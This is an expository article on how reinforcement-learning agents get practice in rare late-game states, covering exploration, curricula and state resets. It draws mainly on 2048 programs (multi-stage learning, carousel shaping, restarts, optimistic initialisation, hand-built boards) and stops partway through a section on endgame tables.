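# Reaching rare late-game states in reinforcement learning: exploration, curricula and state resets

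## Why an untrained agent almost never sees the endgame

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent isn't told whether its action was right, so it has to learn which actions lead to reward by trying them. The reward may come long after the action that led to it.

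In a long game, an untrained agent plays badly and loses early, so it gets almost no practice with late-game positions. A high score or a win often depends on those positions. Designers commonly respond by starting some practice games partway through or close to the end.

An episode is one play of the game, from a starting state until the game ends. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It often assigns a probability to each legal action and samples one. A value function estimates how much reward the agent will collect, on average, from a given state onward if it follows its policy.

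An agent can learn by improving its value function and then picking the action that leads to the highest value. In temporal-difference learning, the agent updates its estimates after each move, shifting the estimate for the state it left slightly towards the sum of the reward it received and its estimate for the state it reached. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly. They play a batch of games, then raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of those that turned out worse. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice for long games. PPO reuses each batch for several rounds of adjustment and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20 percent, before it collects new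 games.

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find a better one, so designers usually add some randomness. The epsilon-greedy rule has the agent make a random move a small fraction of the time. The softmax rule makes it more likely to choose actions with higher estimated values. PPO already samples its actions from a probability distribution, and its objective can include an entropy bonus, a small term that favors more random policies.

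### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose each move an agent makes is fatal with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that it is still playing after n moves is (1 − e)ⁿ. For small e this is close to exp(−en), so survival depends on the product of the risk per move and the number of moves. An agent that makes a fatal mistake once in a thousand moves on average has about a 95% chance of surviving fifty moves, but only about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of surviving thirty thousand.

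The puzzle game 2048 supplies real numbers for n. Its board has sixteen squares, which hold tiles numbered with powers of two. The player slides all the tiles in one of four directions, and two equal tiles that meet merge into one of double the value, which the game adds to the score. After every move a new tile appears on an empty square: a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1, as Jaśkowski (2016) sets out in *Mastering 2048 with Delayed Temporal Coherence Learning*. Play ends when the board is full and no two neighbouring tiles match. (The game counts as won at the 2048 tile, but the player may go on.)

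Merging tiles does not change their sum, so the sum grows only when new tiles appear, by an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 per move. Reaching a 65,536 tile therefore takes about 65,536 / 2.2 ≈ 30,000 moves, and in practice a few more because there are other tiles on the board. The table gives the chance of surviving long enough to reach each of four tiles.

| Tile | Moves needed | e = 1/100 | e = 1/1,000 | e = 1/10,000 |
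|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 233 | 10% | 79% | 98% |
| 2,048 | 931 | 1 in 12,000 | 39% | 91% |
| 32,768 | 14,895 | 1 in 10⁶⁵ | 1 in 3 million | 23% |
| 65,536 | 29,789 | 1 in 10¹³⁰ | 1 in 10¹³ | 5% |

In the bottom row, an agent that makes one fatal move in 10,000 survives long enough to reach the endgame in about 5 percent of its games, which is plenty to learn from. An agent that makes one in 1,000 practically never reaches it, because it survives that long only about once in 10¹³ games.

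Early in training, agents rarely get past the low tiles. In *2048: Reinforcement Learning in a Delayed Reward Environment* (2025), a PPO agent's highest tile after 5,000 training games was 512. Making a 512 tile takes under 1 percent of the moves needed to make a 65,536 tile. Five thousand games is a short training run, so this result is weak evidence of what PPO could eventually do.

If every move carries the same risk and the game has no natural end, (1 − e)ⁿ is also the share of the agent's training moves that come after move n. Jaśkowski gave each of his learners a standard budget of 10¹⁰ moves. With that budget, an agent whose e stayed at 1/1,000 would make, on average, about a thousandth of one move beyond the 65,536 mark. As an agent improves during training, e falls, but it falls first in the positions the agent practises most, which are the early ones.

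Constant risk is a simplification that understates the danger of the late game in 2048. The best program in *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (Guei, Chen and Wu, 2021) reached the 32,768 tile in 72 percent of its games. If its risk per move had stayed the same for another 15,000 moves, it would have reached 65,536 in about 52 percent of games (0.72 squared). In very large tests, it did so in 0.02 percent. Some of that gap must come from the board, because the player has to build a second 32,768 tile while keeping the first and a descending series of others on the same sixteen squares. Some may also come from lack of practice, but the two percentages alone cannot show how much each cause contributes.

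### A chain of twenty steps

In 2048, the agent doesn't reach late positions because it loses first. A game's ending can also be out of reach because the agent must take a long series of correct actions before it gets any reward. A toy problem is more useful here than a real game.

Suppose an agent faces a chain of twenty steps. At each step, one of two actions leads onward and the other ends the episode, and the only reward comes at the end of the chain. An untrained agent choosing at random passes each step half the time, so it passes all twenty with probability 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. On average, it needs about a million episodes, totaling about two million moves, to succeed once.

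If the agent instead starts one step from the end, it succeeds within about two episodes. We generously assume that one success teaches it that step for good. When the start moves back one step, the agent has only the new step to guess, so it again needs about two episodes. Twenty such stages take about forty episodes and about 230 moves in all.

An agent that starts from the ordinary beginning must get all twenty steps right by chance in the same episode, so the probabilities multiply. If training starts near the end and works backward, the agent has to find only one new step by chance at a time, because it has already learned the steps that follow. The waiting times then add, even though each step is as hard as before.

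Salimans and Chen (2018) tested this reasoning in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* on a problem of this kind, the "blind cliff walk". They counted how many moves a standard policy-gradient learner needed to solve the walk with 95 percent probability, over twenty random seeds. The count grew exponentially with the number of steps N when every episode began at the ordinary start. It grew as N² when episodes began near the end and the start moved back as the agent succeeded, since there are N steps to learn and each takes on the order of N moves.

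The sum is rough because agents never learn a step perfectly. If the agent gets each learned step right 99 percent of the time, it passes nineteen of them in 83 percent of its attempts, and the scheme works. At 90 percent, it passes all nineteen in only 14 percent, so most attempts again fail before the end. The starting point should therefore not move until the agent succeeds reliably from it. The scheme also needs a supply of states near the end, which the ordinary game does not provide. And because the chain has a single route, the agent can only arrive at states it has practised, which is not guaranteed in real games.

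### Nothing to reinforce

Why does the learner on the chain gain nothing from its first million failures? Surely it could at least learn what does not work. The policy-gradient formula shows why this hope fails. In the form that Schulman and colleagues give, the learner estimates the direction in which to change its policy by averaging, over all the moves in a batch,

∇ log π(a | s) × A.

The first factor is the change in the network's parameters that would make the chosen action a more likely in state s. The second, the advantage A, measures how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted. If a batch contains no reward and the value function has learned to predict zero, every advantage is zero, so the average is zero and the policy doesn't change. Early in training, the value network's predictions are still arbitrary, so the advantages are noise, which is no better.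 An entropy bonus would still change the policy, but it pushes the agent towards uniformly random play, which is roughly where an untrained agent begins.

A larger batch may not solve the problem, even though a large enough one will in principle contain a success. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) proves that even the exact gradient, which has no sampling error, can be too small to be useful. Its example is a chain in which each state offers four actions and the policy gives the right one a probability below 1/4. With H intermediate states, and H large enough, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3) to the power H/4. For a thousand states that is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹. A learner that uses only the gradient cannot distinguish this terrible policy from an optimal one. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) derives a similar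 result from the strong assumption that positive rewards are improbable under every policy, including good ones.

The proof concerns one family of methods. Agarwal and colleagues point out that older algorithms, which explore a small environment systematically and keep a table with an entry for every state, solve the chain in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its length. But a large game has too many states for such a table, so nobody can run these algorithms on one. The learners people do run on large games have no realistic chance of solving the chain.

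### Discovery and coverage

Writers on the subject tend to file everything so far under "exploration". That merges two problems which have different causes and, often, different remedies.

In a discovery problem, the agent never finds a reward or finds one too rarely to learn from it. The twenty-step chain is a pure example. The standard example among real games is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. *Reinforcement learning*, a write-up of an agent for the online strategy game Generals.io, reports that an agent moving at random on a full-size board almost never captures the enemy general, so it almost never receives the win-or-loss signal it is meant to learn from.

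In a coverage problem, rewards are frequent and the agent learns from them easily, but it gets too little practice in the late states. 2048 is an example. Each merge earns an immediate reward, and an untrained agent makes merges in its first game. Yet Jaśkowski notes that only a small fraction of episodes gets to the later stages.

A formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* makes the distinction sharp. For a policy stored as a plain table of probabilities, the gradient for action a in state s is proportional to

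d(s) × Q(s, a),

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s (with later moves discounted somewhat) and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect after taking action a there. Either factor can ruin the product. In a discovery problem Q is zero or nearly so wherever the agent goes. In a coverage problem Q may be very large in the late states, but d is minute there, and the early states dominate the update. A neural network does share what it learns between similar states, so some skill will carry over from early positions to late ones. How much carries over depends on how alike the two are.

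The two problems also produce different learning curves. An agent with a discovery problem scores at or near zero however long it trains, while one with a coverage problem improves steadily and then levels off. Guei and colleagues describe such a plateau in 2048, where temporal-difference learners tend not to reach large tiles even when their average score has nearly leveled off.

Training in Slay the Spire 2 can cover the game very unevenly. In this card game, the player builds a deck over three acts of fights, and a winning run takes several hundred decisions. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave their agent small rewards for each floor it cleared and each boss it beat, so it got frequent feedback. In an early measurement at the lowest difficulty, the boss of the last act accounted for 7 percent of one policy's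 decisions and 59 percent of its losses. Per decision, the final fight was about nineteen times as deadly as the rest of the game. Some of those losses may not have come from mistakes in the fight, since a deck built badly in the first act can make the last one unwinnable. But the agent got so little practice there that it had little chance to learn which losses it could have avoided by fighting better.

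The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Intrinsic reward, an extra reward for reaching novel states, addresses discovery by giving the agent something to learn from where the game gives no reward. It seems less useful for an agent that already earns reward on most moves but dies too soon. Starting episodes late in the game can help with either problem, which is one reason the technique has been used in such different games. A single game can also pose both problems in turn. Once the agent has found its first reward, it may still reach the states beyond it too rarely to learn how to play them.

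### Why more random moves do not help

When one mistake ends play, raising the share of random moves improves neither discovery nor coverage, even though it is the obvious way to explore more.

Random moves broaden an agent's coverage, but they can also keep it from reaching the endgame. The careful 2048 player from the table makes one fatal move in 10,000, which gives it a 5 percent chance of lasting 30,000 moves. If it made 1 percent of its moves at random and, for illustration, one random move in ten were fatal, the random moves would add a risk of 1/1,000 per move, ten times its original risk. Its chance of lasting 30,000 moves would fall to less than 1 in 100 trillion. The agent would see more variety, but nearly all of it in the early game.

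Experience with 2048 supports this. Jaśkowski tried epsilon-greedy moves, softmax and several schemes of his own, and found that any departure from the highest-rated move "significantly inhibits" learning. He suggested that the game's random tiles already provide enough exploration. Guei and colleagues disagreed, and got better results by adding exploration without random moves. They set all the initial value estimates very high, so the agent chose moves it had seldom tried because their estimates were still high.

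Adding randomness doesn't help an untrained agent discover the end of the twenty-step chain, because the agent already plays at random and succeeds about once in a million episodes. Later in training, when the agent has learned part of a route, random moves throw it off the part it knows. Salimans and Chen trained an agent that scored 74,500 on Montezuma's Revenge, but its average fell to 8,400 when they made it take a random action with probability 0.01, a low rate by the usual standards of exploration. This was a single agent that had learned one long route through a deterministic game, so it was probably more brittle than most.

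Random moves take little compute, and they are still a good way to learn when a mistake loses only a few points and play continues, or when a reward is only a few steps away.

### Choosing where practice begins

If the agent cannot reach late states by playing, the designer can start it there with a reset, which places the simulator in a chosen state. The program can load a saved game, replay recorded actions from the beginning, or construct the state directly, for instance by writing tiles onto an empty 2048 board. The start distribution gives the probability that a training episode begins in each state. The game's rules normally set this distribution (2048 starts with two random tiles on an otherwise empty board), but resets let the designer choose a different one.

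Sutton and Barto's chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* explains that an agent cannot improve its estimate for an action it never takes in a state, because it has no results to average. One solution is to give every pair of state and action some probability of being the start of an episode. The chapter calls this the assumption of exploring starts and warns that it cannot be relied on in general, especially when the agent learns from a real environment rather than a simulated one. Nobody can reset a real environment at will. A computer game is about the most favourable case, but even there the designer needs control over the program that an ordinary player does not have.

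The designer of an agent for a large game also cannot start episodes from every state. Guei and colleagues put the number of possible 2048 boards at 18¹⁶, or about 10²⁰. Jaśkowski's budget of 10¹⁰ moves could visit at most one in ten billion of them, though many of those boards would never arise in play. The designer therefore has to choose which states to start from and how often, and that choice can determine whether learning succeeds. Bhandari and Russo, in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), use a chain to show that policy-gradient learning can get stuck at a poor policy when the start distribution is not exploratory.

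Changing the start distribution also changes what the agent learns to be good at. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* accordingly uses separate symbols for the distribution from which training starts (μ) and the one on which the policy's performance counts (ρ). PPO corrects for changes in its policy since it collected a batch, but not for episodes that began in unusual places. Chen and Xie therefore call an update from such episodes "a heuristic step" towards winning complete runs, which may or may not help.

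For that reason they always evaluate on complete runs from the ordinary start, as any fair test must. Success from late positions is easy to measure and rises quickly, but it can mislead badly on its own. An agent that has mastered only the last ten steps of the chain wins every episode that begins there, but only about one in 1,024 from the ordinary start.

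## 2048 with value tables: restarting from saved late boards

2048 is convenient for testing late starts because a program can save a board as sixteen numbers and resume play from it at any time. The programs in this section also keep their value estimates in lookup tables, which makes it fairly easy to work out how practice on one board affects the agent's play on another.

A slide moves every tile as far as it will go, and a tile formed by a merge cannot merge again in the same move. A direction is legal only if it moves at least one tile. To get a 32,768 tile, the player must merge two 16,384 tiles, so the score slightly more than doubles with each new largest tile. The score is about 210,000 when the first 16,384 tile appears and about 450,000 when the first 32,768 tile does.

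The board is most crowded just before the player makes a new largest tile. Each move adds a 2 or a 4 to the board, so the sum of the tiles must pass through 32,764 or 32,766 before the player can make a 32,768 tile. Because every tile is a power of two, a board with either sum has at least thirteen tiles. The player must therefore survive with at most three empty squares before a run of merges clears most of the board. As a result, games often end just short of a large tile, but those that get past it usually go on for some time. Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2016) call this the survival phenomenon in *Multi-Stage Temporal Difference Learning for 2048-like Games*.

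### Lookup tables over board patterns

Szubert and Jaśkowski (2014), in *Temporal Difference Learning of N-Tuple Networks for the Game 2048*, used many small tables instead of one table covering every board. An n-tuple is a fixed choice of n squares, such as the top row or a two-by-three block. Its table has one entry, called a weight, for each combination of tiles those squares can hold. If a square can be empty or hold one of fifteen tiles, a tuple of six squares needs 16⁶ weights, or about 17 million. To value a board, the program looks up one weight in each table and adds them. It also does this for the board's rotations and reflections, so one table serves all eight orientations.

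The program assigns a value to each afterstate, which is the board after the slide and before the new tile appears. For each legal direction, it adds the points from merging to the afterstate's value, then plays the direction with the highest total.

This example shows one update with four tables, ignoring the rotations. Suppose the weights for the current afterstate are 1,200, 900, 1,100 and 800, so its value is 4,000. The next move merges two 32 tiles for 64 points and leads to an afterstate with a value of 4,136. The new estimate is 64 + 4,136 = 4,200, which is 200 more than the old one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program raises the value by 20 points by adding 5 to each weight. If the game had ended instead, the new estimate would have been 0, and the program would have subtracted 100 from each weight.

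All boards with the same tiles in the same six squares share a weight, so practice on one teaches the agent something about the others. But practice on a pattern with an 8,192 tile teaches it nothing about the same pattern with a 16,384. Jaśkowski notes that a person would play a board in much the same way if every tile were doubled, whereas an agent with value tables must learn the two boards separately, "by heart". Little of its early practice therefore carries over to patterns that contain the large tiles, which makes late practice especially important.

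After a million training games, Szubert and Jaśkowski's best agent made the 2048 tile in 98 percent of its games and averaged 100,178 points. Its best score in a million test games was 261,526, well short of what a 32,768 tile requires. Their tables had no entries for that tile because they knew of no credible report of anyone making one. Late rewards also changed the pace of training. Progress slowed after about 100,000 games and picked up again some 200,000 games later, which they attributed to the agents having learned to build 16,384 tiles.

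### Training one stage after another

Yeh and colleagues enlarged the tables to include the 32,768 tile, but their program still could not reach it. They suspected that weights learned mostly from earlier play gave poor estimates once a 16,384 and an 8,192 tile were taking up space on the board. Their remedy, multi-stage learning, splits the game into stages that begin when certain large tiles first appear, and gives each stage its own set of tables.

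In the three-stage version, the agent first trains for 5 million ordinary games. It then stops learning and plays until it has saved 100,000 boards, each from the moment a 16,384 tile first appeared. A second set of tables, with all weights initially zero, trains for 5 million games that start from these boards, taken in rotation. The agent then saves boards that hold both a 16,384 and an 8,192 tile, and a third set of tables trains from those. In a test game, the agent starts from an ordinary opening board and switches to the next set of tables as it reaches each of these tile milestones.

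The result depended on whether the agent searched. A 1-ply player compares only the boards its next move can produce. A 3-ply player uses expectimax search, which looks through three of its own moves, averages over the random tiles between them, and uses the tables to value the boards at the end. With 3-ply search, three stages raised the rate of reaching the 32,768 tile from 0 to 13.78 percent of 10,000 games, and the average score from 321,496 to 350,394. At 1-ply, the rate was 0.06 percent, and the average score fell from 159,565 to 143,958. At 3-ply, the rate was 18.31 percent with five stages and 16.82 percent with six.

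Yeh and colleagues then added features such as the number of empty squares, lowered the learning rate and based each update on several later moves instead of one. This version reached 32,768 in 31.75 percent of 10,000 games and made a 65,536 tile in one of them, the first they knew of. The method also worked in Threes, the game from which 2048 derives, where training in three stages raised the rate of reaching the largest tile from 0.45 to 7.83 percent with 3-ply search.

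The staged agent differed from the single-stage agent in two ways: it practised from late boards, and it had separate tables for them. The single-stage agent also had plenty of late practice. It trained for 15 million games, and by the end it was reaching a 16,384 tile in 26 percent of games at 1-ply. It may therefore have played up to 4 million games past that tile, not far below the 5 million that the second stage received. The separate tables, rather than the late starts, could easily account for much of the gain.

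### Random moves, stages and borrowed weights

Jaśkowski's 2016 program started with the same tables. He first replaced the fixed learning rate with temporal coherence learning, which gives each weight its own rate and lowers it once the weight's errors start to change sign. This alone raised the average score from 141,456 to about 250,000 at 1-ply and from 237,026 to about 333,000 at 3-ply.

His trials of random exploration, by contrast, all made learning worse. He published no figures for them and didn't test the cause, but one possible reason is the update rule, which moves each board's value towards that of the board the program actually reaches next. After a random blunder the next value is low, so the program lowers the value of a good board because of a mistake that its normal play would avoid. Szubert and Jaśkowski's earlier program didn't have this flaw, since it always computed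 the new estimate from the best next move, and epsilon-greedy exploration merely failed to help there.

A second reason would apply to both programs. Strong players keep their tiles in descending order, and one wrong slide can ruin an arrangement that took thousands of moves to build. The agent then plays the rest of the game on disordered boards that good players never reach.

Jaśkowski next divided the game into sixteen stages, one for every 4,096 in the sum of the large tiles, but still started every game from the beginning. The stages slowed learning at first, because the program had to learn each new set of tables from scratch. He fixed this with weight promotion. The first time the program looks up a weight in a later stage, it copies the corresponding weight from the stage before. With promotion, the sixteen-stage program averaged 400,124 at 3-ply after 4 × 10¹⁰ training moves. A single-stage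 program with larger tables and about as many weights in total averaged 326,267.

So separate tables can help a great deal even when no game starts late, which makes it even less clear what produced Yeh and colleagues' gain. A fair test of late starts therefore has to give both programs the same stages.

The single-stage program also played worse with 3-ply search as training continued. Between 10¹⁰ and 4 × 10¹⁰ training moves, its average score at 3-ply fell from about 336,000 to 296,000, while its 1-ply average stayed near 250,000. The agent trains without search, and Jaśkowski calls this decline overfitting to 1-ply play. He introduced late starts to counter it.

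### Carousel shaping

Carousel shaping stores the boards at which the agent enters each stage and starts training games from every stage in turn.

1. Whenever play crosses from one stage into the next, the program saves the board in a list for the new stage. Each list keeps only the latest 1,000 boards.
2. The first game of a cycle starts from the ordinary beginning. The agent plays until it loses, learning after every move.
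3. The next game starts from a random board in the second stage's list, the one after that from the third stage's list, and so on. Each game again runs until the agent loses, so it may pass through several stages.
4. When the program comes to an empty list or has used the last stage, it goes back to the ordinary beginning.

Suppose the agent gets through each stage with probability 0.8. If every game starts from the beginning, 3.5 percent reach the sixteenth stage (0.8¹⁵). In a full carousel of sixteen games, an average of 4.9, or 30 percent, play that stage, including the one that starts there. Each stage gets the same number of starts, but later stages get more practice because games that started in earlier stages also reach them.

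Multi-stage learning freezes each stage before training the next. Jaśkowski objected that what the agent later learns about the endgame then can't change how it plays earlier on. In the carousel, training continues in all stages, so a better estimate at the start of one stage gradually alters the values at the end of the previous one. The lists of saved boards also keep changing, so they reflect how the agent plays now rather than how it played millions of games ago. The carousel gives the agent more practice in stages it rarely reaches, but it can't offer a board from a stage the agent has never entered.

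Jaśkowski tested the carousel on two programs, both with sixteen stages and weight promotion. The second also had redundant encoding, which adds smaller tuples contained in the larger ones. The smaller tuples add no new information, but a pattern of three or four squares appears on far more boards than a pattern of six, so its weight becomes useful sooner. The table gives average scores over five training runs each, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

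| Program and search depth | Without carousel | With carousel |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, 3-ply | 393,289 ± 26,496 | 432,701 ± 13,005 |
| Basic, 1-ply | 265,435 ± 8,511 | 258,616 ± 5,784 |
| Redundant encoding, 3-ply | 469,779 ± 10,920 | 491,398 ± 19,458 |
| Redundant encoding, 1-ply | 319,433 ± 2,708 | 311,426 ± 9,633 |

With 3-ply search, the carousel raised the basic program's score by 10 percent and the other program's by 5 percent. With 1-ply search, it lowered both programs' scores by 2 to 3 percent.

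The intervals overlap in all four rows, though only barely in the first. Overlap alone doesn't show that a difference is due to chance, so it is better to compute an interval for the difference. If the runs are independent, the gain in the first row is roughly 39,000 ± 30,000, which excludes zero. The gain with redundant encoding is about 22,000 ± 22,000, which is borderline, and neither of the losses at 1-ply is individually distinguishable from zero. Averaging the two programs gives a gain of about 31,000 ± 19,000 at 3-ply and a loss of about 7,400 ± 7,200 at 1-ply. The benefit to the searching player is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The harm to the other player is smaller and less certain. Redundant encoding by itself added 76,000 points at 3-ply, about twice as much as the carousel did.

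With both techniques and one second to search before each move, Jaśkowski's best program averaged 609,104 points over 100 games and made the 32,768 tile in 70 percent of them. With the same tables but only a 1-ply search, it made that tile in 19 percent of games.

### Why the searching player gained

Jaśkowski's explanation is that a player who looks further ahead depends more on accurate estimates of the later stages. Taken literally, this is weak, because a 3-ply search looks only two moves further than a 1-ply search in a game that can last tens of thousands of moves. A more convincing version is that the 3-ply player survives longer. In tests of the final tables, it reached a 32,768 tile in 50 percent of its games. It therefore spends much more of its time on late boards than the 1-ply player whose games trained the tables, and the carousel shifts training towards those boards.

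The loss at 1-ply occurs because every program trained for the same 4 × 10¹⁰ moves, so each move of late practice replaced a move of early practice. The 1-ply player depends more on the early game because its games end sooner. Yeh and colleagues gave the same reason for their own drop at 1-ply, where the staged agent had 5 million games of first-stage training and the agent it was compared with had 15 million.

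Guei and colleagues later ran an experiment that supports this explanation, though they ran it for another purpose. They kept a fully trained first stage unchanged and added a second stage, which they trained for a further 100 million games from boards with a 16,384 tile. The late practice did not weaken early play, and this time the 1-ply player improved as well, from an average score of 370,194 to 404,288.

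Deeper search may also be more affected by errors in the value tables. A 1-ply player compares at most four boards, while a 3-ply search examines many more and favours those with the highest values, including any whose values are too high because training rarely reached them. Starting training from late boards would correct some of these errors. Nobody has measured how much each effect contributes. Testing both players from the same saved late boards would help to separate the effects, because it would remove the difference in how often the players reach such boards.

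### Restarting from the middle of the last game

Carousel shaping needs a definition of stages, but *Evaluation of Multi-staging and Weight Promotion for Game 2048* (Matsuzaki, 2017) uses a restart rule that works without one. When a game ends, the agent returns to its midpoint and plays on from there with new random tiles. When that attempt ends, the agent returns to the point halfway between where the attempt started and where it ended. It repeats this until the stretch to replay is no longer than 100 moves, then begins a new game.

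If a game lasts 8,000 moves and every later attempt ends at about the same point, the agent restarts from moves 4,000, 6,000, 7,000, 7,500, 7,750 and 7,875. The last 1,000 moves then make up 31 percent of its practice instead of 12.5 percent. The rule concentrates practice just before the agent's losses, so a weak agent restarts from early boards and moves on to later ones as it improves.

Matsuzaki combined this with backward learning, in which the program waits until the game is over and then updates from the last move to the first. A loss can then affect the values of all the boards in the game in one pass. When a program updates after each move instead, the effect of a loss moves back only one board per game, or a few with more elaborate updates.

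His best program split the game into eight stages according to the largest tile. After 4 × 10¹⁰ training moves, the same number as Jaśkowski's, it averaged 225,078 points at 1-ply and 453,776 at 3-ply. *2048 tdl*, an open-source program that uses backward learning and restarts, had similar averages of 201,381 and 419,479.

Neither source compares the same program with and without restarts, so these numbers cannot show what the restarts contributed. The nearest comparison is between Matsuzaki's single-stage program, which used restarts and averaged about 206,000 at 1-ply and 365,000 at 3-ply, and Jaśkowski's, which did not use them and averaged about 251,000 and 296,000. Again, practice on late boards goes with better play with search and worse greedy play. Matsuzaki's 3-ply average also kept rising over the period in which Jaśkowski's fell. This is at most a hint about the effect of restarts,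 because the 365,000 has an interval of ± 50,000 and is the best of the last three measurements, and the programs also differ in other ways.

### High values for untried boards

Guei and colleagues tried to get past the same plateau without changing where games start. Most of the programs above initialize every weight to zero. Because all rewards in 2048 are positive, zero is a pessimistic estimate, and untried patterns are valued below familiar ones. An agent that always plays the highest-valued move will therefore tend to avoid untried patterns, including those that the first board with a 32,768 tile is bound to contain.

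Optimistic initialisation starts with high value estimates instead of low ones. With eight tables and an initial value of 320,000, every weight starts at 40,000. Actual results are usually worse than the initial estimate, so each visit tends to lower the weights involved. This makes the agent explore without random moves, avoiding the blunders that spoiled the earlier attempts. The weights for late boards keep their high values longest, because the agent visits those boards least.

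A single-stage agent with eight tables and weights starting at zero never made a 32,768 tile in its 1-ply tests, even after 100 million training games. When the weights started high, it made one in 21.75 percent of games, and its average score rose from 309,208 to 361,471. A total starting value of 40,000 left the rate at zero, while 80,000 raised it to 21 percent. The method helped less in a smaller network of four tables. With an ordinary learning rate, no starting value got that network to a 32,768 tile, and the higher values lowered its average score. With temporal coherence learning, it made the tile in 5.3 percent of games.

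The results of the agent that started from zero suggest that 2048 is not only a coverage problem. By the end of training, the agent made a 16,384 tile in 85 percent of its games, so it must have had a lot of practice with such boards. But its best scores stuck at around 385,000, which corresponds to a board with a 16,384, an 8,192, a 4,096 and a 2,048 tile, just short of the next big merge. More of the same practice apparently would not have helped, because the agent had settled into a way of playing that failed when the board was most crowded, and nothing in its training led it to try another.

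The table compares the two remedies using Guei and colleagues' two-stage results. It shows how often the agent with eight value tables per stage made a 32,768 tile at 1-ply.

| Initial value | One stage | Second stage trained from 16,384 boards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26.7% |
| 320,000 | 22.2% | 30.2% |

Either remedy gets the agent past the barrier, but the gain from using both is much smaller than the sum of their separate gains. The smaller network shows the same pattern. However, the second stage adds new tables as well as late starts, as it does in Yeh and colleagues' agent. Because 85 percent of ordinary games already reach a 16,384 tile, starting every game there cannot add much practice, so most of the 26.7 percent probably comes from the new tables.

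The final program, which reached the 32,768 tile in 72 percent of games, used optimistic values, two stages and a 6-ply search. It averaged 625,377 points, and Guei (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, still ranked it first among programs that learn. Its second stage trained from saved boards, so the program did use restarts. By then optimistic values were not essential, as the program averaged 592,390 without them. It averaged 574,150 without the second stage. These two averages and the full program's all have intervals of about ± 30,000 to 40,000. Removing the search lowered the average much more, to 412,785.

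The program also compensates for gaps in its training during play. Once a 32,768 tile is on the board, the program finds the largest tile value missing below it and halves every tile above that value. It then chooses its move using the modified board, for which its weights have had more training. This tile-downgrading raised the average score by about 39,000 points, roughly what the carousel had added to Jaśkowski's basic program, and required no extra training.

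## 2048 and Tetris with a small neural network: building late positions by hand

The programs that restarted from saved boards first had to reach those boards in play. In 2048 a designer can skip that step by placing large tiles on an otherwise empty board. Kyoung Whan Choe, a developer who publishes as kywch, described doing this in *Scaffolding to Superhuman* (December 2025). He trained a neural network with 3.7 million parameters in 75 minutes on a gaming computer. The network made a 32,768 tile in 71.22 percent of 115,000 games and a 65,536 tile in 14.75 percent.

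The network chooses its moves without lookahead search. Guei and colleagues' value tables, also without search, reached the 32,768 tile in about 30 percent of games at best, after far longer training. Choe's result is therefore remarkable, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the hand-built boards, because the agent also differed from earlier ones in almost every other respect.

### Placing the large tiles

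Choe started some training episodes with high tiles, from 8,192 to 65,536, already on the board. At first the agent got a single high tile, and later combinations of them. He also reserved some copies of the game for the endgame, starting every episode in them from a late position.

Starting with a combination of large tiles matters because it leaves the agent fewer moves to survive. If a board starts with a 32,768, a 16,384 and an 8,192 tile, the agent needs new tiles totaling only another 8,192 to make a 65,536 tile, which takes about 3,700 moves. An agent that makes one fatal move in 1,000 survives that long in about 2.4 percent of its attempts, but practically never reaches the 65,536 tile from the ordinary start. Starting with the 32,768 tile alone helps much less, because it leaves nearly 15,000 moves to play.

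Starting with a single high tile can at least teach the agent to play around a tile that will not merge for thousands of moves, while the other fifteen squares are still free. It may also fix a problem with the network's inputs. Neural networks for 2048 often receive the board as zeros and ones, with a separate input for each possible tile on each square. The connections from the 32,768 inputs are not trained until such a tile appears, because the update to a connection is proportional to its input, which is zero. When the tile does appear, those connections still have their arbitrary initial strengths and disturb the agent's play when it matters most. If Choe's network received tiles in this form, even a crude board with one large tile would have started to train them.

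Practising from boards that already hold a 65,536 tile can help an agent learn to make one, because the value function has to learn what the tile is worth. That worth depends partly on the play that follows, so an agent that has never played on from a 65,536 tile has no basis for the estimate.

Reserving some copies of the game for the endgame lets a designer control how much of the training comes from late boards. Suppose a designer instead starts one episode in ten from a late board, where a weak agent lasts 500 moves, while its ordinary games last 10,000. The late episodes then supply about half a percent of the training moves. If one copy in ten is reserved for the endgame, a tenth of the moves come from there, however quickly the agent loses, because all the copies advance at the same rate. PufferAI, the company behind the PufferLib library that Choe used, writes that training usually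 runs thousands of copies at once, so a designer can set this share quite finely.

Hand-built boards can give the agent a tile it has never made, which carousel shaping can't do because it reuses boards the agent has already reached. But the designer may build boards that never arise in play, or whose tiles would be arranged differently in a real game, and the agent then spends its time learning to handle them. This risk is fairly small in 2048, because sixteen numbers describe the position completely and a long run of merges leaves a few large tiles on a nearly empty board. The designer still needs some knowledge of good play to decide where the large tiles go.

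### What endgame tables do

Choe compared his agent with a search program that stores terabytes of endgame tables and makes the 65,536 tile in 8.4 percent of games. An endgame table lists the best move, calculated in advance, for every position of a certain kind. Such tables are another way to deal with the shortage of late practice, because the program calculates endgame moves instead of learning them.

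A smaller program of the same type, *2048 ai*, shows how this works. Suppose nine large tiles, from 16,384 down to 64, fill a three-by-three block in one corner. They add up to 32,704, so one more 64 in the right place lets them all merge into a 32,768. The program tries to build that 64 while moving only the bottom row and the right-hand column. Until then, each of those seven squares is empty or holds a tile from 2 to 32, so there are at most 6⁷, or about 280,000, ways to fill them.

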